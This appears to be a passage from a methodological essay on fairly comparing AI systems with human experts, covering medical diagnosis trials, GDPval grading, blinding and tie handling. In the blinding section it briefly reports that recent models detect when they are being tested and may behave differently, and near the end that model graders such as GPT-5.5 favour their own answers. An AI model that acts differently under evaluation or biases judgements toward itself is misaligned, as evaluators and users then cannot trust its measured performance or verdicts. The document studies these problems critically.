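EchoNet's interval for the difference in correction rates (−13.2 to −7.7 points) matches the one given by the simple formula for independent cases, so it seems to leave out the differences between the 25 sonographers. If their correction rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the interval would run from about −13.8 to −7.0. EchoNet's conclusion would still hold easily, but accounting for these differences could overturn a result that only just met its margin.

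### Human scores from earlier studies

The easiest way to get a human comparator is to take a score from an earlier study. The comparison then depends on constancy and on using the same cases, rules and marking. A famous comparison in image recognition shows how thin the human evidence can be. In 2015 a Microsoft team led by Kaiming He reported an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, and said this surpassed the human level of 5.1%.

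The human figure came from Russakovsky and colleagues' description of the ImageNet competition. It was the error rate of one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval for that score is about 4.0% to 6.2%, so a difference of 0.16 points is too small to be meaningful. A second person, who had practised less, got 12% wrong on 258 images. If the researchers had used that score as the human level, AI would have passed it years earlier.

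Some human baselines are estimated without anyone taking the test. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was for years a standard measure of language models, and developers often compared their scores with an "expert" level of 89.8%. Hendrycks and colleagues, who created the test, estimated this number using 95th-percentile scores where the questions came from real exams with published results, and educated guesses elsewhere. The estimate was a reasonable rough target, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model that scores 90% outperforms human experts.

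The AI and the humans can also be tested on different cases within one study. Microsoft's physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, whereas the headline accuracy of 85.5% for MAI-DxO covers all 304. Nori and colleagues noted that AI systems tended to do better on the 56, so the mismatch probably made the AI's lead look smaller than it was. In another study, a mismatch could just as easily make the lead look larger.

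Researchers who have to reuse a human score from an earlier study can check it by testing a few new people on a sample of the cases under the current rules. If the new people score well above or below the earlier score, the earlier score is unusable. This check takes a small fraction of the expert time a full comparison would need.

### Matching time, cost and attempts

A study can rarely give an AI and a person equal amounts of every resource. If both have the same time, the AI will usually cost much less, and if both have the same budget, the AI can make many more attempts. Researchers therefore have to decide which resource to match, and the sensible choice is the one that limits the work in practice.

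TasteVal gave the people and the models the same 40 processor hours, because the aim was to find out how much research each could produce with a fixed amount of computation. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about one thirtieth as much as an expert's. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that spending the same money on both could improve the model's results substantially. A laboratory could run 30 attempts for the price of one by an expert and keep the best, because each problem has a validation score that shows which attempt went well. But 30 attempts would also use 30 times as much computation. A laboratory should therefore compare at equal computation or equal cost depending on whether it is short of processors or money.

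The comparison should also account for the number of attempts. The version of MAI-DxO that scored 85.5% ran several simulated panels on each case, and a final panel chose among their answers. A single panel without a budget scored 81.9%. The difference is small, but the human counterpart of the larger system would be several groups of doctors with a committee choosing among their answers. Extra attempts are fair if the AI would also get them in practice.

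The right comparison sometimes requires unequal conditions. In a 1967 paper, Schwartz and Lellouch imagined a drug that makes tumours more sensitive to radiation and that patients must take for 30 days before radiotherapy. Researchers could make the control arm wait 30 days too. This would isolate the drug's effect, but no doctor would delay radiotherapy without a reason. To find out which treatment is better for patients, researchers should start radiotherapy at once in the control arm and accept that the arms differ in timing as well as drug. Schwartz and Lellouch called the first kind of trial explanatory and the second pragmatic.

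Comparisons of AI with people divide in the same way. If the claim is about ability, for example that an AI reasons better than doctors from the same facts, both sides need the same information and enough time to use it. If the claim is about which option to choose, each side should work as it would in practice. The AI may then keep its speed and low price, and the doctor should have colleagues, books and the patient in the room. For a remote clinic with one generalist, a generalist is the correct comparator even on a specialist's case, and Nori and colleagues say their system might help in such places. But that generalist has textbooks, so the 36% from the later study is a better guide than the 22%.

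The same reasoning applies to AI tools. Nori and colleagues barred their experts from using AI to reach their conclusions, as did Jaffe and Sherburn. The ban was necessary to measure what people can do without AI. But where professionals already use AI every day, a ban takes away one of their usual tools. An employer deciding whether to replace them needs to know how the AI compares with people who use it.

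## Comparing AI alone with people who use AI

According to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, 81% of US physicians "use AI in their practices", compared with 38% in 2023. A study that compares AI with unaided physicians may therefore use a comparator that patients will rarely see.

However, the 81% is the share of physicians who reported "any awareness or use" of AI, not just use, according to the Association's full report, *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,342 who answered the question, 72% picked at least one of 17 listed uses, and another 9% were unsure which ones their practice offered. The 2023 survey had no "unsure" option, so it is fairer to compare its 38% with the 72%, which is a little less than double. These figures are physicians' own reports, which the Association did not check.

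Only 17% of the physicians used AI to help with diagnosis, so the unaided physician is still the usual comparator for a claim about diagnosis. The most common use, at 39%, was summarising research and standards of care, up from 13% in 2024. This makes the comparator less clear for a claim about treatment, because a physician who looks up the standard of care in an AI summary is not really unaided. As more physicians do this, the constancy assumption fails for human scores from a few years ago, because those scores no longer reflect how physicians work.

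### The dispute in JAMA

Medical associations generally expect AI to assist doctors. But in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in JAMA in August, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, whether or not the doctors use AI, at five "cognitive" tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines and managing chronic diseases. They expect AI to be ready to do some of this work on its own by 2030.

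The first step of their argument is that AI already matches or beats doctors at these tasks. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) lists the main evidence, including the AMIE and MAI-DxO studies, which put the doctors at a disadvantage by making them use text chat or work without books and colleagues. The essay also cites better evidence for a much narrower task, from a randomised trial in which real patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with the help of a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

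Emanuel and colleagues then argue that once AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who checks its work will tend to make the result worse. One reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. This tendency is strongest among highly trained experts. Another reason is that doctors who rely on AI may lose their own skills. According to the essay, chess computers playing alone had overtaken even the best teams of people and computers by 2017.

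Two of the four authors could profit if the conclusion is accepted. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, a health technology company, and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI. Their financial interest is a reason to check the evidence carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated patients and that a few recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better.

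John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). He said physicians have to stay in the loop and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model treating them in an emergency room. He also asked, "is simply performing a diagnostic test the practice of medicine?" His organisation represents doctors, so it has an interest in the answer too.

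Whyte's chest pain example shows what patients want, which matters but does not show who gives better care. His question about diagnostic tests concerns the estimand, since a doctor's job includes many tasks that these studies leave out, and it is a good reply to anyone who wants to replace doctors altogether. But Emanuel and colleagues limit their claim to five tasks, and Whyte offered no evidence that doctors with AI do those tasks better than AI alone. Testing that claim requires studies that measure doctors alone, doctors with AI and AI alone on the same cases.

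### Two trials of doctors using GPT-4

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to two arms. Physicians in both arms could use their normal reference sources, and those in one arm could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. They had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Graders who did not know which arm each physician was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

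The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial did not show that GPT-4 helped. It also did not show that GPT-4 made no difference, because the interval includes a gain of 8 points, the effect the team had planned the trial to detect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes the same point.

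GPT-4 alone scored 92% in a third arm, which the researchers added as a secondary analysis. A researcher entered each of the six cases three times, and the graders marked the 18 answers along with the physicians'. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it, though the confidence interval was wide, from 2 to 30 points.

The main weakness of the GPT-4-alone arm is that it used a prompt the researchers had refined over several attempts, whereas the physicians had to write their own. Of the 25 physicians with access to GPT-4, nine had used such a model once or never. The gap between physicians with access to GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone therefore reflects both the doctor's involvement and the better prompt. Researchers could separate these effects by showing some physicians the answers that the refined prompt produced. The researchers also did not randomise this arm,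 but that matters less because everyone faced the same cases.

The 92% is also a share of the available points, not the share of cases diagnosed correctly. The final diagnosis counted for only about a tenth of the points, and most of the rest rewarded listing evidence, which a language model does quickly and thoroughly. Goh and colleagues warned against using their result to justify diagnosis by AI without a doctor's oversight, partly because clinicians had selected and summarised the facts of each case.

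*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a second trial by an overlapping team, with almost the same design. The trial gave 92 physicians up to five cases about what to do next for a patient, such as whether to order a biopsy or wait. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.2. Because the researchers randomised these two arms, this is good evidence that GPT-4 raised the scores.

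It is less certain that GPT-4 improved the physicians' decisions as much as their scores. Graders did not deduct points for wrong statements, so writing more could raise a score but not lower it. The preprint *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (2024) acknowledges that physicians with GPT-4 might have scored higher merely because they wrote more. The published version adjusts for answer length, which reduces the gain to 3.7 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 6.7.

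GPT-4 alone, again tested in an added arm with the researchers' own prompt, scored 43.7%. This was 0.9 points higher than the physicians who used it, with an interval from −7.2 to 9.0. We can't conclude from the trial that the two were equally good, because either could be 7 points better. GPT-4 alone did not even score significantly higher than the physicians without it, because the comparison rests on only 25 answers.

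A third study, by McDuff and colleagues, used difficult published cases and a medical model from Google. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives the study's results as the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was among the first ten suggestions. The last column of the table below shows what fraction of the gap between unaided physicians and the AI closed when physicians used the AI.

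| Study | Physicians without the AI | Physicians with the AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |

These shares are imprecise, but they show how poorly an AI's score when working alone predicts what people will achieve with it. GPT-4 outscored unaided physicians by much more in the first trial than in the last, yet it seemed to help physicians less in the first. AI alone scored highest in all three studies, as Emanuel and colleagues would expect, though by less than a point in the last.

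### When combinations gain and when they lose

A simple calculation shows why a doctor can make a good AI worse. The doctor's choice matters when the two disagree and one of them is right. Let a be the share of cases that only the AI would get right, and b the share that only the doctor would. The doctor accepts the AI's answer in a fraction k of the first group and keeps their own in a fraction r of the second. If the pair never find an answer that both would have missed, they beat the AI alone when

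b × r > a × (1 − k)

The left side is the share of cases in which the doctor corrects the AI, and the right side is the share in which the doctor overrules a correct answer.

Suppose that a doctor diagnoses 70% of cases correctly and an AI 85%. Both are right on 62%, only the AI on 23% and only the doctor on 8%. If the doctor accepts correct advice 80% of the time and rejects wrong advice 60% of the time, the doctor corrects the AI on 4.8% of cases and replaces its correct answer with a wrong one on 4.6%. Together they get 85.2% right, almost the same as the AI alone.

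Suppose that a newer AI gets 95% right, so that only the AI is right on 27% of cases and only the doctor on 2%. With the same judgement as before, the doctor corrects the AI on 1.2% of cases and replaces its right answer with a wrong one on 5.4%. The pair get 90.8% right, much better than the doctor alone but worse than the AI alone. To match this AI, the doctor would have to accept its correct advice about 96% of the time.

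*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did not outperform whichever of the two was better alone. Medical Economics reports that where people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone.

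This supports the second step of the JAMA argument, though only as an average over past experiments. Most of those experiments must have used older kinds of AI, because the search for studies ended seven months after the release of ChatGPT. Emanuel and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which concluded that doctors with AI "neither outperformed medical AI alone" nor surpassed the better of doctors alone and AI alone. This finding does not show that adding a doctor makes the AI's results worse.

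k and r can also change, because people can learn when to trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the studies in the meta-analysis and finds that most gave participants little chance to learn, for example by not telling them whether their answers had been right. When participants received both this feedback and explanations from the AI, the combination of person and AI tended to do better than the better of the two alone. When they received explanations without feedback, it tended to do worse than the better of the two alone. Because these results come from different studies, something other than feedback may explain the difference. But a one-hour experiment without feedback may well underestimate the performance of a radiologist who works with the same AI for a year and later sees the biopsy results.

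### A trial in Nairobi clinics

All of this evidence comes from experiments, most of them with written cases. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) tested AI assistance with real patients. The trial took place in and around Nairobi in 16 Penda Health clinics, where most patients see a clinical officer, a health worker with a three-year diploma. AI Consult, a tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the officers' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they were free to ignore.

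The researchers randomised 103 officers instead of individual patients, because an officer who had learnt something from the AI would still know it when treating the next patient. The primary endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI arm (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control arm (2.0%). After adjustment, however, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the AI. The direction reversed because the two arms were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 329 patients in the AI arm and 24 in the control arm, while another had 90 in the AI arm and 585 in the control arm. The adjusted figure is the better estimate because it accounts for differences between clinics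 and between officers, but a result that depends so much on adjustment deserves some caution.

The trial also measured how officers worked. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations and judged diagnoses, notes and treatment plans better in the AI arm. *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), an announcement from the British research centre NIHR Birmingham BRC, put this result in the headline. Ranji's reply to the JAMA essay, *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, stressed instead that the process improved but the outcome did not.

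Ranji is right that better notes do not necessarily mean healthier patients, but he overstates the result when he writes that AI "did not affect" treatment failure. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The upper limit of 1.08 would have met a 20% non-inferiority margin like MASAI's, but the researchers had not set one, and they warn against treating the result as proof that the tool is equally safe.

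The trial had no AI-alone arm, so it can't show whether the AI would have done better without the officers, but it does show how often they departed from its advice. The panel judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of the 1,000 red alerts it examined. Officers followed it fully in 20%, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. An earlier study in the same clinics, *Safety of a large language model based clinical decision support*, had similar results. The AI's guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of 1,469 records, but officers left their notes unchanged in 62% (some of which presumably needed no change).

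Treatment succeeded for 98% of patients in the control arm, so even advice that everyone followed could have had only a limited effect on this endpoint. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support*, had studied 39,849 visits to Penda clinics and reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Many such errors do no lasting harm, since people often recover from a minor infection whatever the clinic prescribes. To predict how much an AI will improve patients' health, researchers therefore need to know not only how accurate it is, but also how often staff will follow its advice and how often that advice will change the patient's outcome.

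### Members of the public with a chatbot

When patients use a chatbot by themselves, the gap between what the AI can do and what people achieve with it can be much larger. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having a medical problem at home. Doctors had written ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control arm, whatever they would normally use, which was mostly an internet search.

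Given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often and was significantly more likely to name a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. By the measure in the table above, the share of the AI's lead that people gained was negative.

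Bean and colleagues had records of the conversations, so they could see where the information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the opening message was incomplete, and in nine of those 16 the person never mentioned any further symptoms. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

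People also lost information when they chose their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions people listed at the end, 39% were correct, so people were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions. The k in the earlier formula was low because people without medical training could not tell which advice to accept.

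The usual substitutes for testing with people did not predict these failures. Models sometimes scored above 80% on medical exam questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real ones. The difference between what a model does alone and what people do with it also matters in studies of misuse, where the danger depends on what a novice can achieve with a model.

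The study has limits. The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully. The models are also old now, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. Researchers would have to test this with real users, since a higher exam score would not show it.

These results also complicate the idea of "AI alone", because in Goh's trials and in Bean's direct test of the models, a doctor had already put the relevant facts into the written case that the AI worked from. An AI that replaced a doctor would have to get those facts from a patient. Part of the credit for the 94.9% therefore belongs to the doctors who wrote the scenarios, and no chatbot service for patients achieved that score. A chess computer is given the whole position, so the comparison with chess fails for the same reason. AMIE did collect the facts itself, but from actors who had learnt their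 parts and may have been easier to question than ordinary patients.

To settle the dispute in JAMA, researchers would have to randomly assign ordinary patients to doctors who use AI or to AI alone, and then follow their health. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, as in Nairobi, and the margin allows 20% more failures, each arm would need about 26,000 patients for a power of 90%. That is more than five times as many as in the Nairobi trial, and accounting for similarities between patients of the same doctor would raise the number further. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that current rules on liability, regulation and payment limit how far anyone can test AI alone on real patients.

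## Blinding graders, participants and the AI system

If researchers randomly assigned patients to doctors or to AI alone, most patients would know which one they had, and this could change how closely they followed the advice and what they reported afterwards. An expert grader who recognises an AI's work may mark it up or down for that reason. An AI model that detects a test may also behave differently in it than in ordinary use. Researchers can often blind graders but seldom participants. Blinding the AI used to take no effort, but the latest models often detect signs that they are being tested.

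### GDPval

OpenAI built GDPval to measure how well AI does paid office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and software development. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, and a task takes an expert about seven hours. The results cover 220 of the tasks. For each one, experts from the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took over an hour. Each model attempted each of the 220 tasks three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model.

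Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the seven models tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with the human experts. Patwardhan and colleagues described this as "just over half the tasks" in the first version of the paper and corrected it to "just under half" in a later version.

The blinding was incomplete. The team removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content, and acknowledged in a footnote that graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The paper does not measure how often graders noticed such signs. The direction of any bias is also unclear, because a lawyer might mark an AI's brief down out of worry about being replaced, or mark it up because they are impressed that a machine can write one at all.

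The graders also disagreed with each other. Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their scores. Average agreement was 71%, whereas two graders who picked winners at random would agree half the time. Agreement was higher for weak models, whose work is easier to tell from an expert's, so it must have been below 71% for the strongest models.

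This disagreement pulls scores towards 50%. Suppose that one piece of work in each pair is truly better, that there are no ties and that graders make mistakes independently. Agreement of 71% then means each grader is right about 82% of the time (0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71). An AI whose work is better on 30% of tasks would appear to win 37%, and one whose work is better on 90% would appear to win 76%. When other experts looked again at a sample of GPT-5's losses, they judged the AI's work better in about 23% of their ratings.

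### Ties and "parity"

GDPval's charts mark 50% as parity with experts, but the headline score counts every tie in the AI's favour. If w is the share of comparisons that the AI wins and t the share of ties, the score is w + t. An AI exactly as good as the experts wins as often as it loses, so its score is

w + t = (1 − t)/2 + t = 50% + t/2

If an AI is as good as the experts and graders declare ties in 10% of comparisons, whichever side gets credit for the ties scores 55%. The table shows what Claude Opus 4.1's score of 47.6% would mean at different tie rates.

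| Ties | AI wins | Experts win | AI's score if ties count half | Score of an equally good AI with all ties counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 47.6% | 50% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 52.4% | 42.6% | 55% |
| 20% | 27.6% | 52.4% | 37.6% | 60% |

The experts won outright in 52.4% of comparisons, and the other 47.6% were AI wins or ties. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* described the 47.6% as how often the AI "did better than an industry expert". The public leaderboard now gives wins alone as well as wins plus ties, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Calderon and colleagues' annotator test avoids the problem by counting ties for both sides.

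Newer models score so much higher that ties hardly affect whether they beat the experts. A 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* by the same team put the top model at about 74% wins or ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experts won only 15.1% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, so it won more often than it lost unless almost 70% of comparisons were ties. The tasks were still in use in September, when the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) compared how many steps GPT-6 Astra and other new models needed to complete them.

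### Results by file format

The scores in the 2025 paper depended heavily on the type of file the task required. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 46% of comparisons on PDFs, 45% on spreadsheets and 48% on slides, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5 won 36% on spreadsheets and 22% on plain text.

The Decoder suggests that neat layout impressed the graders even when the content was no better, and that this advantage disappears in plain text. That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different work, so they may be harder for AI. Plain text may also make an AI's phrasing habits easier to notice, and graders who recognised them may have marked the work down. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to put the same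 content into different formats and grade it again.

### Emergency diagnoses with the style removed

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) went further than GDPval by removing style from the answers before grading. The study used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two experienced internal medicine physicians and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after an emergency physician's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care.

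The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024) explains how the team disguised the lists. A program extracted the diagnoses from each answer, and a language model spelled out the abbreviations, so that "PE" became "pulmonary embolism". This left a plain ranked list without reasoning or commentary. An emergency physician on the team compared 100 of these lists with the originals and found that the meaning had changed in only one, where the diagnoses had turned into a list of tests. The team corrected it by hand.

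Two other physicians, both study authors, then graded the lists. They had already read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, to decide the true diagnosis. The table shows how often a list contained that diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
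| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues found significant differences at the first two stages. At admission, o1 led the better physician by only two patients out of 76.

To check the blinding, the graders guessed whether each list came from a person or an AI, or answered "can't tell". The first grader answered "can't tell" on 83.6% of lists and guessed right on 15.2%. The second answered "can't tell" on 94.4% and guessed right on 3.1%. If these are all shares of the full set, the first grader guessed wrong on only 1.2% of lists, so about 93% of this grader's guesses were right. The second grader was right on about 55% of guesses, which is little better than chance, since half of the lists came from each source. If the 15.2% is instead a share of the guesses alone, the first grader was wrong on about 85% of guesses, which is also far from chance.

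The team called the blinding successful. It worked for most lists, but some evidently still contained a clue that the first grader could recognise. These clues probably do not explain o1's 12-point lead over the better physician at the first assessment. If the grader recognised 15% of both the AI's and the physicians' lists at every stage, producing that lead would have required changing the verdict on about two in five of the recognised lists, always in the AI's favour. The second grader would also have had to agree, because the two settled their differences by discussion.

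The same paper reports larger leads for AI, but with weaker blinding. On five cases about how to manage a patient, taken from the second trial by Goh and colleagues, an early version of o1 scored a median of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians without AI. The physicians' scores came from the earlier trial, and the new graders marked only the model's answers, with no human answers mixed in to hide the source. A detailed marking scheme limits how much a grader's opinion of AI can matter, and a gap of 55 points is too large for bias alone to explain. Still, the emergency study is better evidence because its graders saw both kinds of work in the same form.

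Removing the style also narrowed what the study measured. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, the computer scientist Gustavo Carneiro objected to a press release that said the AI had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions". The task was to list diagnoses as a second opinion, whereas an emergency doctor mostly has to decide what to do next. The score also excluded explanations that might have helped or misled a colleague.

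### Guessing worse than chance

In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians*, Buckley, Conci and colleagues (2025), a team that included several of the same researchers, tested CaBot, an AI that writes the kind of discussion an expert gives of a difficult case in the New England Journal of Medicine. To imitate the experts' style, CaBot received two of their discussions of similar cases, and its instructions discouraged bullet points and concluding sections. Five physicians saw 31 pairs of texts, one by CaBot and one by the expert who had originally discussed the case, and guessed wrong more often than right about which was which.

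The physicians named the source correctly for 16 of the 62 texts (26%). Physicians who could not tell CaBot's discussions from the originals would have been right about half of the time, but Buckley and colleagues concluded that the physicians were "unable to distinguish" the two.

Bang's blinding index, which EchoNet's team also used, is the share of right guesses about a text's source minus the share of wrong ones, with "can't tell" answers included in the total. It runs from −1, when every guess is wrong, to 1, when every guess is right. Researchers calculate it separately for each arm because a grader may favour one answer. Someone who labels every text "AI" has an index of 1 in the AI arm and −1 in the human arm, without having told the two apart. The average of the two indices is zero whenever graders give the same mix of answers in both arms, so an average far from zero in either direction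 means they responded to a real difference between the texts.

The CaBot texts came in pairs, so the 62 answers amount to 31 decisions. Eight were right, 22 were wrong and one was "unsure", which the team counted as wrong. The index is (8 − 22)/31, or −0.45, in both arms. In the next table, the percentage of wrong guesses in the emergency study is 100% minus the right guesses and the "can't tell" answers, and that study's indices combine both arms.

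| Graders | Right | Wrong | Couldn't tell | Index | Right when they guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brodeur and colleagues, first grader | 15.2% | 1.2% | 83.6% | 0.14 | 93% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, second grader | 3.1% | 2.5% | 94.4% | 0.01 | 55% |
| Buckley and colleagues, five physicians | 26% | 71% | 3% | −0.45 | 27% |

Both graders in the emergency study are within the usual limits of −0.2 and 0.2, but the CaBot physicians are far outside them. They got only eight of 30 pairs right, and random guessing would produce a result that low less than 1% of the time. They evidently saw a consistent difference between the texts but attached the wrong labels to it. If they had reversed every guess, they would have been right on 73% of the pairs they judged. One physician saw "human speech patterns" in a text by CaBot and "AI speech patterns" in one by a doctor. With only five physicians,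 however, one or two people with a firm but mistaken idea of how AI writes could account for much of the result.

Mistaken guesses about who wrote a text can bias ratings as much as correct ones. The physicians rated CaBot's texts higher than the experts' on all four measures of quality, including the diagnoses and the citations. If they thought people had written most of CaBot's texts and trusted human work more, that would have raised CaBot's ratings. They could also have liked a text first and then concluded that a person must have written it.

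Drug trials have the same difficulty, since patients who get better tend to guess that they received the real drug. This was one reason the 2010 edition of the CONSORT guidelines stopped asking researchers to report how well their blinding had worked. A guess is still useful if the grader explains it. A comment about phrasing suggests that blinding failed, whereas a comment about the quality of the diagnosis may only reflect the result. As AI improves, graders may start to assume that the better work is the AI's, and disguising the style will not prevent this.

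### Whether style is part of quality

One objection to removing style is that clients pay for it. A consultant whose slides have overlapping text has done worse work than one whose slides are readable, even if the numbers are identical. GPT-5 often made such errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. When Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its files and gave it extra help, including selecting the best of four attempts, the black squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Part of that gain presumably came from better formatting, which would have benefited a client.

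But style can affect judgments that should not depend on it. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), 149 American physicians compared unlabelled answers from four AI systems to questions that doctors had asked at work. Every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was the longer of the two. Longer answers may contain more correct detail, but they are not more accurate just because they are longer.

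How much style to remove depends on the estimand. For a claim about diagnosis, a plain list is enough, and anything more gives graders a reason to reward good writing. For a claim about finished reports, researchers should keep the layout and clarity, but they can still remove features that identify the author without helping the reader, such as a model's name or a favourite punctuation mark. Having the AI imitate human style, as CaBot does, preserves more of the text. But it tests a version of the AI that most users won't have, and a careful imitation can seem more human than text written by a person.

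Researchers can also have the same work graded twice, once as written and once after an editor has put both sides' work into a common format. Suppose experts prefer the AI's report on 55% of tasks in the first round and 45% in the second. Presentation then accounts for 10 percentage points. The first figure applies to a firm that sends reports straight to clients, and the second to one that rewrites everything in its own template. Someone needs to check the edited versions against the originals, as in the emergency study, because an editor may correct one side's mistakes or introduce new ones.

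### AI models as graders

Expert graders are slow and expensive, so many researchers use language models instead. This works best when the answer is easy to check. Buckley and colleagues had GPT-4.1 decide whether a list included the correct diagnosis, and it agreed with physicians 86% of the time. Choosing the better of two long reports is harder. GDPval's automated grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

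That five-point gap is an average, so it does not show which side the grader favours. Suppose human graders prefer the AI's work on 40 of 100 tasks, and a model grader gives a different verdict on ten. If five of those verdicts favour the AI and five favour the person, the score is still 40%. If all ten favour the AI, it rises to 50%, which looks like parity. The model agrees with the human graders on 90% of tasks in both cases. GDPval's grader agreed less with experts when it judged the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models tend to favour their own answers, and they recommend human experts as the main graders.

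Feng and colleagues' study shows how large this effect can be. They gave GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 the same unlabelled pairs of answers that the physicians had compared. The physicians ranked GPT-5.5 last on accuracy, with losses exceeding wins by 21 percentage points, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers when it was the grader. Its average rank correlation with the physicians was −0.20, where 1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse. Claude's was 0.27 and Gemini's 0.47. Pooling the three models' verdicts did not help and gave a correlation of −0.07. These correlations are rough because there were only four systems to rank, and the physicians also disagreed with each other on about a quarter of comparisons.

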